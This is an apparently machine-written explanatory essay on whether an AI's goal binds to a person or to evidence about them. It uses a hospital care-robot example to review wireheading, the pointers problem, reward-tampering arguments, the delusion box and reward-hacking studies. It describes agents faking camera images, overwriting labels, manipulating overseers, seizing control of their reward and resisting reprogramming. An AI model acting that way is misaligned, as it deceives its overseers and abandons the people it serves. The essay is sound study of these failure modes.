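# Whether an AI's value pointer binds to persons or to its evidence about persons

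## What it means for an AI's goal to be about a person

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that serves people learns about them only through data, such as camera images, written staff reports and user ratings. Both its training and its later decisions depend on these data. Its goal can therefore be about the people themselves or about the data that usually accompany people in a certain condition. While the data are accurate and the system cannot alter them, nobody can tell from its behavior which goal it has. The two goals lead to different actions once the system can alter the data, or can make things that resemble people closely enough to pass for them. Researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend) have written about this problem since at least 2004, under names that include "wireheading", "environmental goals" and "the pointers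 problem".

### A robot, a patient and a nurse

Suppose a hospital trains a care robot to keep one patient, Ana, well. Ana's condition affects her face and the way she moves. A camera in her room records an image. A nurse down the corridor looks at the image and writes a note. A program turns the note into a number, 1 if the nurse reports that Ana is well and 0 if not. The number goes to the robot, and the learning algorithm adjusts the robot so that 1s become more frequent.

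Ana's condition leads to the number through a causal chain. Her condition is a distal cause, meaning it comes early in the chain, while the image and the note are proximal causes, meaning they come late. The number comes at the end. It is a reward if the robot learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and a label if the hospital attaches it to stored examples as the correct answer. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the small program the "implemented reward function", an object that converts information about the state of the world into a real number for the agent to maximize.

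Any fairly capable robot also has a world model, an internal model of what exists and how it changes, which it uses to predict its observations. The robot observes pixels, but it has to infer Ana's pain from a grimace or from the way she holds her arm. Her pain is therefore a latent variable of the robot's model, meaning a quantity that the robot infers and never observes directly.

A utility function assigns a number to each possible world, higher for better, as Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* explains (Arbital is a website of reference articles on alignment). An agent has to receive a reward, but a world in which Ana is well can have high utility even if the robot never hears of it. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* contrasts agents whose only goal is to maximize expected reward, and which may hijack their own reward function, with a future design whose utility function "encodes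 value for states of affairs". This contrast only partly settles whether a goal is about a person, because the content of the camera image and the number in the robot's memory are also states of affairs, and a utility function can be defined over either. *Universal agents and utility functions* proposes binding an agent to patterns in its environment by simply defining a utility function over them, but admits that "just define" conceals the really hard question.

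A goal's value pointer is the part that determines whom or what the goal is about, and the referent is the thing in the world that the pointer picks out. The hospital intends the referent to be Ana. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) uses "referent" in the same sense when it concludes that an idealized agent that learns its goal from observations "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". The message is the large reward, and the referent is whatever about the world pleased the people who sent it. No observation can refute the hypothesis that they were pleased by sending the reward itself.

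### Four goals that agree for a while

Training could give the robot a goal about Ana, the image, the note or the label. The table shows which actions achieve each goal.

| What the robot does | Goal: Ana is well | Goal: the image shows her well | Goal: the note reports her well | Goal: the label is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats Ana's infection | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Leaves her ill | no | no | no | no |
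| Leaves her ill and plays an old recording into the camera | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Leaves her ill and rewrites the nurse's note | no | no | yes | yes |
| Leaves her ill and overwrites the label | no | no | no | yes |
| Treats her while the camera is broken | yes | no | no | no |

In the first two rows the goals agree. Let *H*, *I*, *N* and *L* each equal 1 when, respectively, Ana is well, the image shows her well, the note reports her well and the label is 1, and 0 otherwise. Each goal has one of these variables as its utility function. If every link is reliable, and the robot can affect the later links only through Ana's condition, then *H* = *I* = *N* = *L* whatever it does. The four expected utilities are then equal for every available action, including bad ones, so we could not tell which goal the robot has even from a record of its mistakes. Real nurses sometimes misread images,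 so the goals differ slightly during training, but they differ much more when the robot gains a new kind of action.

Arbital's *Environmental goals* presents the same situation as a toy problem, with an apricot on a plate in place of a patient and an observer who presses a button on seeing the apricot. Latent variables *E*₁ to *E*ₙ describe the environment, and *E*₁ is the intended goal. In the first phase, the designers restrict the agent's actions to a narrow range in which only the variables up to some *E*ₘ change. The rest stay at zero, and as long as they do, the reward equals *E*₁. Once the designers lift the restriction, some of the variables that had been zero can produce reward while *E*₁ is 0, and can do so more easily than real apricots can. In Ana's ward, one such variable might be whether there is a screen in front of the lens, which was zero throughout training because the robot's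 arm was too short to put one there.

The article predicts that an agent trained by ordinary methods would produce apricots in the first phase and switch to the easier route in the second, but it reports no experiment to support this. Its requirements for a solution are more useful. The agent has to use its wider range of action to pursue *E*₁ more effectively than before, so Ana's robot, for example, should nurse better with a longer arm. An agent that merely stopped learning when the clamp came off would not qualify, nor would one whose designers had given it a sensor that nothing could fool.

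### The pointers problem

So far we have treated "Ana is well" as a plain fact that a goal could refer to if its designers took enough care. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that making a goal refer to such a fact is harder than anything about values.

He models a person as an agent with a utility function *u*(*X*) and a causal world model, a network of variables *X* in which some cause others. Most of the variables are latent, so the agent has to infer them. Eyes detect something like photon counts, whereas people care about trees, cars and one another. The agent has to act on its estimate, the expected utility E[*u*(*X*)], but it values the actual state of the world. For example, someone may want a person who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, and may never find out whether they are. The agent also doesn't need to compute all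 of *u*, because choosing between two actions requires only the difference in expected utility between them. This is how people can value the happiness of strangers they never think about.

An AI might try to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures from different possible worlds and asking them to rank those worlds. Suppose a genocide is quietly going on in a distant country in one of them. The AI doesn't yet know that this matters, so its pictures don't show it, and the person ranks that world about level with a peaceful one. Perhaps a few pictures do include mass graves, most likely in a news broadcast, and the person ranks those low. From this the AI may learn that the person objects to mass graves in the news, and steer towards worlds where the killing goes unreported. The person ranked the worlds honestly and no camera failed, but the AI optimized the person's estimates of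 how good each world was. Ana's robot could fail in the same way without any tampering if it learned from the notes that the hospital objects to pain on camera, and scheduled her painful treatments for the hours when the camera is off.

Wentworth thinks that having the person rank the AI's proposed actions instead of pictures works only if the person can foresee everything the actions would bring about and has an accurate world model that can represent those actions. A premodern thinker could not have ranked a plan that involved genetic engineering. Watching what people do also falls short, because people act on their estimates, and their behaviour does not reveal their concern for anything they cannot affect. The nurse may care a good deal about people on another continent, but nothing she does on the ward shows how much.

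The pointers problem, as Wentworth defines it, is to find which functions of which variables in the world, or in another agent's world model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to explain what "correspond" means here. Sometimes nothing corresponds, as when a person values the happiness of ghosts. Trees, by contrast, are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth and helps with prediction, so even an alien with a very different model would probably find it. The same is surely true of Ana's body. It is less obviously true of her being *well*, and the robot needs both. If the robot reasons with the nurse's model, it inherits her errors about medicine, but a better model may not contain the variable she cares about.

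Wentworth considered this the main conceptual barrier to alignment. Part of the problem looks easier now than it did in 2020, because today's language models handle words such as "patient" and "pain" about as competently as people do, which suggests that their world models contain something close to the human concepts. But an AI can have a concept without having a goal that uses it. For example, a robot may understand what the hospital means by "keep Ana well" and still pursue the label.

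### When the model behind a value is wrong

According to Abram Demski, readers of Wentworth's post took different problems to be the main one. His *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) separates five problems. First, people cannot evaluate options well enough to want an AI to maximize their evaluations. Second, designers cannot write human values out in full, so they need a compact specification that points at them. Third, human behaviour is consistent with too many utility functions, including some that are the exact reverse of the right one, and a preference for simple hypotheses does not rule these out (a result Demski credits to Stuart Armstrong). Fourth, the AI's model may lack the things people value, which Demski calls ontology mismatch and takes to be Wentworth's main subject. Fifth, a system that is still unsure what people value may have an incentive to change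 their values into something easier to satisfy.

Demski illustrates ontology mismatch with depression. People talk as if it were a single hidden condition behind low mood, bad sleep and other symptoms, which is a simple way to think because one latent variable accounts for many correlations. Many psychologists believe instead that the symptoms reinforce one another, with no underlying condition. Suppose Ana is depressed. Her nurse can only think of depression as one thing, but the robot's more detailed model contains all the linked symptoms and no variable for depression. The model does contain the nurse's belief that the depression has gone, so the robot could aim at that belief, which Demski names as the failure to avoid. When a pointer's referent is missing from the robot's model, the pointer can therefore shift down the causal chain, from the patient to what somebody thinks about the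 patient.

Wentworth's remedy is to look for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski doubts that a good one always exists, and would prefer a system that fails gracefully to one that acts on the best of several bad translations. His own criterion is that the robot's estimate of Ana's depression should track the truth according to the human model, meaning that the nurse must believe the estimate correlates with Ana's real state. Correlation with the nurse's own estimate is the wrong target, because the robot could increase it by fooling her. She need not think her own judgement is the best available. She might trust a psychiatrist with a Nobel prize for work on depression more than herself, and she could come to trust a robot in the same way. The criterion is attractive, but it rests on people's beliefs about who tracks the truth, and a persuasive enough system could manipulate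 those beliefs too. Demski therefore treats manipulation as a separate problem that would remain even after the mismatch was solved.

When the model that defined a value turns out to be false, it can be unclear what happens to the value. The answer may seem easy if the value is only that no ghosts be unhappy, since if there are no ghosts, none are unhappy. It is harder in Demski's example, where people explain nearly all their morality, including honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives, by the need to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. On learning the truth, they might drop the explanation and keep the morality. They might discard everything the ghosts had justified and be left with physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or they might go through their values one at a time and ask which they would have come to hold anyway. Even if an AI correctly predicted which of these they would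 do, they might not want it to act on the prediction, because they do not trust their own first reaction. A commenter on Demski's post objected that such minds are contrived, and that most of a person's values never depended on ghosts and would stay the same. That seems right about ghosts, but it is less reassuring about "person" or "well", because a great many values depend on these concepts at once.

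Some proposals make the AI's goal what people would want after long and careful reflection. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggests acting on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther together". In his simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense Fred wants box B. *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a world as how good "I" would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. Both definitions need a person to start from, Fred in one and "I" in the other, and the reflection cannot supply that person. Yudkowsky's procedure begins with "knowledge about you", perhaps a complete readout of the brain, and he remarks that one could give the same name to a process that imagines Fred replaced with a potted plant and decodes the waving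 of the leaves. A robot could make a less obvious version of this mistake. If its pointer for "Ana" refers to the nurse's notes, it will extrapolate the wishes of the character described in those notes, however carefully it does so.

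## How learning from examples selects a link in the causal chain

People often teach an AI what they want by showing it examples, hoping it will learn the concept they had in mind. In 2016 Yudkowsky posed two problems with this, the first in Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*. A teacher who holds a strawberry up to a webcam is trying to tell the AI that a strawberry is one cause of these pixels. If the AI instead learns that a strawberry *is* a pattern of pixels, it could reach its goal by putting a picture in front of the webcam. Hardly anything people want is a pattern of pixels, so a safe method of giving goals to an advanced AI presumably has to find those goals among the causes of its sense data.

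That requirement leaves many possibilities open, because the data have many causes, and so do the labels that mark which examples are good.

### The strawberry and the button

In the second problem, from Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, two teachers train an AI to get a strawberry onto a pedestal in front of its webcam. User1 places objects on the pedestal, some of them strawberries. User2 watches and presses a button when she sees something that looks like a strawberry, and each press labels the scene as a positive example. After training, the AI may supply its own objects, perhaps with User2 still operating the button.

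The causal chain runs from a strawberry farm to a strawberry, to User1 carrying it to the pedestal, to User2 seeing and classifying it, and finally to User2 pressing the button. The designers want to point at the strawberry on the pedestal, and they do so through User2's judgement and button press. Suppose the AI makes a plastic strawberry good enough to fool her, or builds a small robot that runs to the button and presses it. The designers wanted neither, but if the AI checks whether the event counted as a positive example, it finds that the button was pressed. Adding a User3 who watches for fakes and holds an override button only lengthens the chain, since the AI can model and manipulate User3 too.

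Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* assumes that people know well enough what they mean by "strawberry", provided nobody is deliberately trying to fool them. Even so, several concepts sort the training examples equally well. "Things that come from strawberry farms" lies earlier in the causal chain than the designers intended, while "things that make User2 think of a strawberry" and "anything that ends with the button going down" lie later. As long as User2 makes no mistakes, the labels give the AI no reason to prefer one of these concepts to another.

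Then User2 slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. The peel on the control-room floor explains that label, and nothing about strawberries, farms or User2's idea of a strawberry does. To predict the labels as accurately as possible, an AI therefore has to learn that positive examples are more likely when a banana peel is around.

Mistakes like this generally favour the later links. A concept of what gets the button pressed includes strawberries, because they are one of the things that get it pressed, but a concept of strawberries includes nothing later in the chain. In Ana's ward, each link depends only on the one before it, so the note carries at least as much information about the label as the image does, and the image at least as much as her health. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory. Yudkowsky concludes that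 for a learner that understands the whole chain, the most accurate concept will always be "whatever makes the positive-instance button be pressed".

### What a predictable mistake is worth

Accuracy alone, however, would also favour memorizing every example. To generalize, a learner must also prefer simple concepts. We can measure simplicity and accuracy together by adding the number of bits needed to describe a concept to the number needed to state the labels once the concept is given. The learner chooses the concept with the lowest total, and each bit less makes a concept twice as probable.

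Suppose Ana's robot has 1,000 images with the nurse's labels. In ten of them Ana was ill but lay still under a blanket, and the nurse labelled her as well. One hypothesis is that the label records whether Ana is well, with a 1% chance of error. Under this hypothesis a correct label costs −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.0145 bits, and a wrong one costs −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.64 bits. The total is

990 × 0.0145 + 10 × 6.64 ≈ 81 bits.

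Listing the ten exceptions would take nearly the same number of bits, about 78 plus a few more to state that there are ten. The rival hypothesis is that the label records whatever the nurse's way of reading images produces. It predicts the ten wrong labels along with the rest, so it needs no extra bits for them, but it takes *K* more bits to describe because it has to cover the nurse as well as Ana. The concept of the labelling process therefore gives the shorter total description if *K* is below 81, and the concept of the person does if *K* is above 81. Even a small difference can be decisive. At *K* = 40, the labelling process is favored by 41 bits, or odds of about two trillion to one.

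| Labels | Predictable mistakes | The labelling process wins if *K* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | never |
| 1,000 | 1 | 11 bits |
| 1,000 | 10 | 81 bits |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 8,079 bits |

One banana peel is therefore weaker evidence than it seems in the story. Eleven bits are enough to pick one concept out of a couple of thousand, and a theory of how people slip on things would normally take more bits than that. But *K* is counted only once, while the number of bits needed to treat mistakes as noise grows with every new batch of labels. If the nurse keeps making the same mistake, then with enough data a model of her will save more bits than it adds.

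*K* may also be small from the start. If the robot already has a good model of nurses, perhaps because it began as a language model trained on much of what people have written, it only has to refer to that model. It may not even need a model of the nurse. "Ana is well, or she is lying still under a blanket" might be only 20 or 30 bits longer than "Ana is well", and it removes all ten errors. This patched concept doesn't mention anyone's judgement, but a robot that pursued it would treat putting Ana under a blanket as a substitute for giving her medicine.

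Mistakes that the robot cannot predict have the opposite effect. If the nurse's finger slips at random, or for a reason that never appears in the robot's data, both hypotheses need the 81 bits and the labelling process needs another *K*. In this respect, randomly wrong labels are safer than systematically wrong ones. The direction of the mistake also matters, though it doesn't change the number of bits. If the nurse sometimes labels Ana ill when she is healthy, the robot may needlessly avoid some good outcomes, but labelling her healthy when she is ill shows the robot an easier way to get a 1 than making her well.

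Neural networks do not carry out this calculation. Training adjusts their weights in small steps to lower the error, and a network can learn several overlapping concepts that each influence what it does. So the count in bits indicates which way predictable mistakes push a learner and roughly how strongly, but one has to test a particular network to find out what it learned.

### The box and the camera

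Cohen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming any mistakes. Michael Cohen explained their argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In their thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is always an accurate measure of how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the camera's image, and the resulting number goes to a reinforcement learner as its reward. The learner has to work out how its actions affect that number.

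Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. The distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera sees. (There are others, such as that it equals the number sent down the wire from the program.) An agent that believes the distal hypothesis will try to improve the world, because the box's number is defined to measure how good the world is. If the agent believes the proximal hypothesis instead, it has the easier option of changing what the camera sees.

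The agent can test the two hypotheses by writing a number on a piece of paper and holding it between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.4 and the paper 0.9, the reward is 0.9, not the 0.4 that the distal hypothesis predicts. The reward has to follow the paper because the box affects the reward only through the camera. More generally, intervening between two links of a causal chain changes the later link but not the earlier one, so the reward follows the later one. An experiment at that point in the chain can therefore refute the distal hypothesis but not the proximal one.

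In the interview Cohen lists six assumptions behind the conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent will take control of its reward:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out regarding the distal hypothesis as far more plausible than the proximal one.
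4. Experiments are cheap compared with what it stands to gain from them.
5. Its possible actions are rich enough that some course of action would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. An advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent in a contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead the agent to hold up the paper, or do something equivalent. The last two concern what happens when people then try to stop it and it has a reason to prevent them. Cohen does not regard the assumptions as certain, and he has designed an agent that violates the second. He says the point of stating them is to place the uncertainty in specific claims that people can debate.

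The experiment refutes a claim about where the reward comes from, not about what the designers meant by it. Someone who holds a thermometer under a hot tap learns that the reading follows the temperature of the bulb, but doesn't conclude that doctors never cared about fever. A learner could in principle interpret the paper trick the same way, as a case of corrupted evidence. But an agent built to maximize reward, and to use its observations only to predict reward, has no use for the distinction between the reward's source and its intended meaning. The argument applies fully to such agents, and how far it applies to others depends on how they turn observations into goals.

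### Why a goal might stay with the person

The third assumption is the easiest to attack, and Cohen gives a case where it fails. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is a very simple hypothesis. The proximal alternative involves a planet, a computer on it that simulates a chess game, and a reward that depends on the computer's state. This alternative is so much more complicated that a rational agent wouldn't spend any time on it.

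The bias needed to deter the agent from testing grows with the number of steps left. Suppose the agent gives the proximal hypothesis probability *p*, expects to gain *d* per step from knowing that it is true, has *T* steps left and must give up *c* to run the test. On this simple reckoning, the test is worth running when *p* × *d* × *T* is greater than *c*. At a billion to one against the proximal hypothesis, with five rewards left, it isn't. With a million steps left, a possible gain of 0.1 per step and one reward given up for the test, the agent is deterred only if *p* is below one in 100,000, which is a head start of about 17 bits for the distal hypothesis. That head start is small and easy to lose. If a coat falls over the lens one day and the reward follows the camera instead of the box, a distal hypothesis that allows for 1% error loses 6.64 bits, so three such accidents would use up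 the whole head start without the agent doing anything.

Designers could try to strengthen the bias by holding up the paper themselves during training and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count". Cohen points out that a slightly longer version of the proximal hypothesis would still fit: the reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Enough such steps might make the hypothesis so complicated that the agent never considers it, and he would like people to investigate the idea. But an agent that works in hospitals or offices has to understand cameras and computers anyway, and once it does, the proximal hypothesis takes very little to state.

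The fourth assumption fails for an agent that cares only about the near future, because an experiment would take up much of the time it cares about. Cohen considers this short-sightedness one of the more promising ways to make such agents safe. He expects the assumption to hold for an agent with a long horizon, since a clever agent can usually think of an experiment that takes little time or effort. The agent may not even need to run an experiment, because lenses are often covered by accident.

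Another reply starts from Wentworth's idea of a natural abstraction, a concept such as "tree" that many different learners would arrive at because it summarizes what matters about a thing for predicting the rest of the world. If "person" is a natural abstraction, any good world model contains it and a goal can refer to it in a few bits, while an odd mixture of faces, blankets and camera angles would take far more. But having the concept does not ensure that the goal uses it, and the people and programs further down the chain are natural abstractions too. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) apply the term to the user a model talks to, the developer who trains it and the grader that scores its answers, and argue that any capable model has strong reason to represent all three.

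Perhaps the order of learning matters more. A robot might come to care about Ana in its first weeks, when it understands patients but has no idea how labels come about, and the goal might then persist. Yudkowsky worries about the same sequence, because an AI that understands only strawberries during development, and comes to understand User2's psychology later, will behave well until the later concept starts to fit the data better. Whether the early goal lasts in a given system depends on whether the system keeps revising its goal to fit the labels. If it does, an early start gives the person no lasting protection, though it might if the goal has become a settled part of how the system makes decisions.

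The premise has become doubtful for language models. They read about graders, ratings and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so there may be no first phase in which they are unaware of them. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes a shift from earlier systems, which found unintended ways of scoring well by accident, to recent ones, which often reason about how they are being evaluated and act on their conclusions.

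The most general objection is that trained agents need not pursue reward at all. Cohen's interviewers raised a version of it that they credit to Alex Turner, an alignment researcher. On this view, the training process uses reward to select among agents, and the agents themselves may never encounter it. Suppose a breeder picks the dog in each litter that is best at a trick and breeds from it. After many generations the dogs are very good at the trick, but none has ever wanted to be picked. Natural selection is a real example, since it selected people for leaving descendants and most people care about other things.

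Cohen replies that an agent that has to succeed at many unfamiliar tasks must learn what each task requires while doing it. In a new video game, for example, it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with anything it observes. He also doubts that a system could get far more reward than any person could without in some sense trying to. He regards evolution as a slow and clumsy optimizer. A computer can train an agent on imagined situations that have never occurred, whereas evolution has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks.

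I think Turner's point survives the first answer if it is reworded slightly to say that nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning makes reward the goal.

 

Cohen's answers apply to agents that must discover their goals as they go, and he accepts that a narrowly trained system may simply aim at the task. Experiments are therefore needed to determine what a particular system aims at.

### The dissociation test

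Yudkowsky's article on causes and pixels describes what such an experiment would need. The learner should have a causal model of its environment, be able to learn concepts at any level of that model, including raw sense data, and be able to learn and pursue a goal. It should also be able to spoof its own senses or make fake objects. The demonstration succeeds if the learner pursues only the real thing even though it could fake it.

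A dissociation test applies this to systems that already exist. The tester arranges a situation in which helping the person and improving the evidence require different choices, and the AI's choice shows which it pursues. For Ana's robot, the old recording and the broken camera are two such situations. The broken camera is worth including because a robot might avoid faking evidence merely out of caution. In both situations, the robot has to understand what each option would do, or its choice may only reflect confusion.

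The model also must not recognize that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues found that when they stated a grader's preference in the prompt, models sometimes treated the statement as a trap. One model said it would side with the users because graders would reward that, so its choice is useless as evidence that it cares about users.

They therefore changed what the models believed. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, all written as though a certain claim were true. In one copy's documents the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer the opposite style. In the other copy's documents the preferences are reversed. If *R* is the rate at which a copy uses the first style, the measure of grader-following is

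*R*(grader prefers it, users don't) − *R*(users prefer it, grader doesn't).

The researchers set the two parties against each other because, in earlier trials that changed beliefs about one party at a time, the models carried the preference over to the others. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and inferred that the leadership must want it too. OpenAI adds that documents about a style might also make a model use it more just by mentioning it. Neither effect can explain a difference between two copies that have read equally much about both parties and both styles. To check the method, the team trained models to please a known party, and on short Python tasks the method identified the right party each time.

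The main results compare checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that was meant to increase capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete the job only by breaking that promise. An early checkpoint broke it 40% of the time if its documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 24% if they described the grader as rewarding honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The tendency to side with the grader also rose on average across 14 coding evaluations, while there was little change in conflicts between other parties.

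This is a problem for two of the replies. The model could have used the concept of user, developer or grader, and training moved it towards the grader, so the naturalness of a concept did not determine which one it used. What the model had learned first did not keep control of its behaviour either. The result also counts against a simple version of Turner's view, on which the model had only acquired habits that happened to score well. Both copies of the late checkpoint had been through the same reinforcement learning, but they behaved in opposite ways because they had different beliefs about the grader.

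Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, so their result does not show that the model wanted reward for its own sake. Siding with the grader's preferences also falls short of seizing control of the number that the grader writes. In the example of Ana's ward, the late checkpoint resembles a robot that works for the nurse's verdict, and nobody has shown that it would overwrite the label. The measurements cover a narrow range of coding tasks, and the researchers warn that a model may follow its grader in such tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

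Other evidence is harder to interpret. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that a model cheated on a task 80% of the time with the original prompt, 70% when asked not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. The designer's wishes evidently had little influence on the model, but a habit of cheating would explain this as well as a goal of pleasing the grader. An exchange in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* involves the same ambiguity. One participant finds it easy to get Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, to agree that its users dislike work that only looks successful, but nearly impossible to get it to act accordingly, which suggests "an overpowering urge" more than a goal of satisfying anyone. Another participant replies by citing the experiment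 with contrasting beliefs. Both may be right, about different models or different tasks for the same model.

### Keeping the concept from moving down the chain

Yudkowsky discusses three remedies. The first is conservatism, in which the AI achieves its goal in ways that closely resemble the positive examples. If User1 got every strawberry from the supermarket, the AI goes to the same supermarket and buys the same brand. This rules out plastic strawberries and robots with tiny legs. It also removes most of the reasons for wanting an advanced AI, since a care robot that used only the treatments in its training data could never improve on them. And if some of the positive examples are mistakes, as with Ana under her blanket, a conservative AI would repeat those mistakes.

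The second remedy is for the AI to notice the ambiguity and ask. Ana's robot might ask whether the hospital wants her to be well or wants the nurse to think she is. It has to ask in words, or describe a hypothetical case from several angles and in enough detail that people can see what is going on. It must not try out the case. If it makes a convincing fake and waits for the label, the label will be positive, and if it presses the button itself, it will learn that pressing the button works. Like putting the paper in front of the camera, both actions damage the channel through which people were supposed to answer. Asking in words is better, but it relies on the AI to describe the alternatives honestly and on people to understand the description.

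The third is to limit how complicated the concept may become. The designers would have the AI learn a simple, direct relation between what is on the pedestal and the button, and forbid that relation to pass through User2's mind or the force on the button. Yudkowsky thinks that current machine learning could begin to do this. He worries that the AI might still learn a property of the object on the pedestal so intricate that it amounts to a model of how User2 would react to the object. The forbidden concept would then return, though nominally it would still be about strawberries.

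He suggests several ways to prevent this. An algorithm might detect when a concept of the object starts to contain facts that belong to User2, or regularization (a penalty on complexity during training) might force everything about her into one part of the model. Designers might also cap complexity at the level the AI has reached once it has learned strawberries well enough. Judging by the bit count, such a limit can keep out a full model of the nurse, which takes thousands of bits. It is much less likely to keep out the blanket, which takes 20 or 30, because "well" is itself a complicated concept and a limit loose enough to allow it leaves room for a small patch.

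Yudkowsky recommends testing such methods in a toy model where the stand-in for User2 makes regular mistakes and the AI can reach the labelling button. The test phase should then add something absent from training, such as a new pattern in the mistakes or a new way to reach the button, to imitate an AI that has become more capable since it learned its goal.

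## Tampering with cameras and other sensors

The nurse's note and the label depend on the camera image, so if Ana's robot controls the image, it also controls them. Sensor tampering means changing how observations depend on the world so that they look better than the facts, for example by playing an old recording into the lens. An agent might tamper because it has worked out that doing so serves its goal, or only because tampering happened to earn reward during training. Theoretical work has concentrated on the first case. In experiments, it is often hard to tell the two apart.

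### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what an agent would do if it could rewrite its own observations. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world, which they call the inner environment. At each step the inner environment produces an observation *o*ᵉ, and the box turns it into the observation *o* that reaches the agent:

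*o* = *d*(*o*ᵉ).

The agent chooses the function *d*, which is a program. Each action has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary act such as moving an arm. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged. The inner environment has no access to the program, so nothing in it can react to what the agent does with the box.

The agent is an idealization modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could run it. Ring and Orseau compared four versions of the agent that differ in what gives them utility and how they weigh the future.

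The reinforcement-learning version receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It can program the box to replace the reward with 1 and leave the rest of the observation alone. However, it may not be sure that there is a box. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. If the agent uses the box, it gets 1 per step when the box exists and at least 0 when it doesn't, so this choice is worth at least *P*. If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets *r* when the box exists and at most 1 when it doesn't, so this choice is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*). Using the box is therefore better whenever

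*P* > *Pr* + 1 − *P*, which rearranges to *P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

The threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, for *r* = 0.5 and 1/1.1, or about 0.91, for *r* = 0.9. An agent that already earns a lot has less to gain, so it needs to be surer of the box.

These thresholds are upper limits because the derivation uses the assumptions least favorable to tampering. It assumes that the agent gets nothing if it is wrong about the box, and that honest work would have earned the full reward of 1 in a world without the box. If honest work earned *r* with or without the box, the threshold would be at most *r*, which is 0.5 and 0.9 in the two examples. It would be far lower for an agent that could try the box for one step and return to work if nothing happened. Rewarding Ana's robot well for honest work would therefore delay tampering, but would rule it out only if honest work earned the maximum.

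The goal-seeking version can achieve its goal once, and the value of achieving it halves with every step of delay. The goal is a function of the agent's observations, for example that the image shows Ana smiling. If the box can produce the required observations in *k* steps and honest work would take *l* steps, the agent uses the box when *P* > 2^(*k* − *l*). If faking the images takes 3 steps and curing Ana takes 10, any probability above 1/128, which is less than 1%, is enough.

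The prediction-seeking agent gains utility whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Once it believes a box probably exists, it programs the box to output a simple sequence that it can predict forever. Both this agent and the goal-seeking one have to replace their observations, so using the box stops them from seeing the world. The reward-seeking agent can keep observing the world because it only has to overwrite one number, its reward.

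The knowledge-seeking version gains utility when its observations rule out environments it had considered possible. Observations it wrote itself rule out nothing about the inner environment, so it will not use the box consistently. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. It would make a poor nurse, though, because it doesn't prefer Ana to be well and could learn as much from her getting worse.

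Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", and say they give proofs only where possible. The result for the knowledge-seeking agent, for instance, concerns a version that already knows its true environment, and they only expect the learning version to behave similarly. The argument about the reward-seeking agent assumes the agent has explored enough to consider the box sufficiently probable. The argument about the goal-seeking agent assumes the goal is a function of observations, so it doesn't cover an agent whose goal is about the contents of its world model.

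Ring and Orseau also considered what happens when the environment can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the code either stays as it is or becomes a "simpleton" that always makes the box output 0. The reward-seeking agent's best policy is then the same as that of an agent that wants only to preserve its code, because with its code intact it can give itself the maximum reward forever. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a dilemma, since they need real observations to notice threats but fake ones to gain utility. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The hospital's robot, in this position, would have a reason to stop the staff from reprogramming it, which would be a second problem besides the false image.

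### A picture in front of a working camera

The delusion box gives the agent complete control of its input. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Tom Everitt and his co-authors describe a more gradual kind of control. They write the observation as

*O* = *O*(*S*; Θ),

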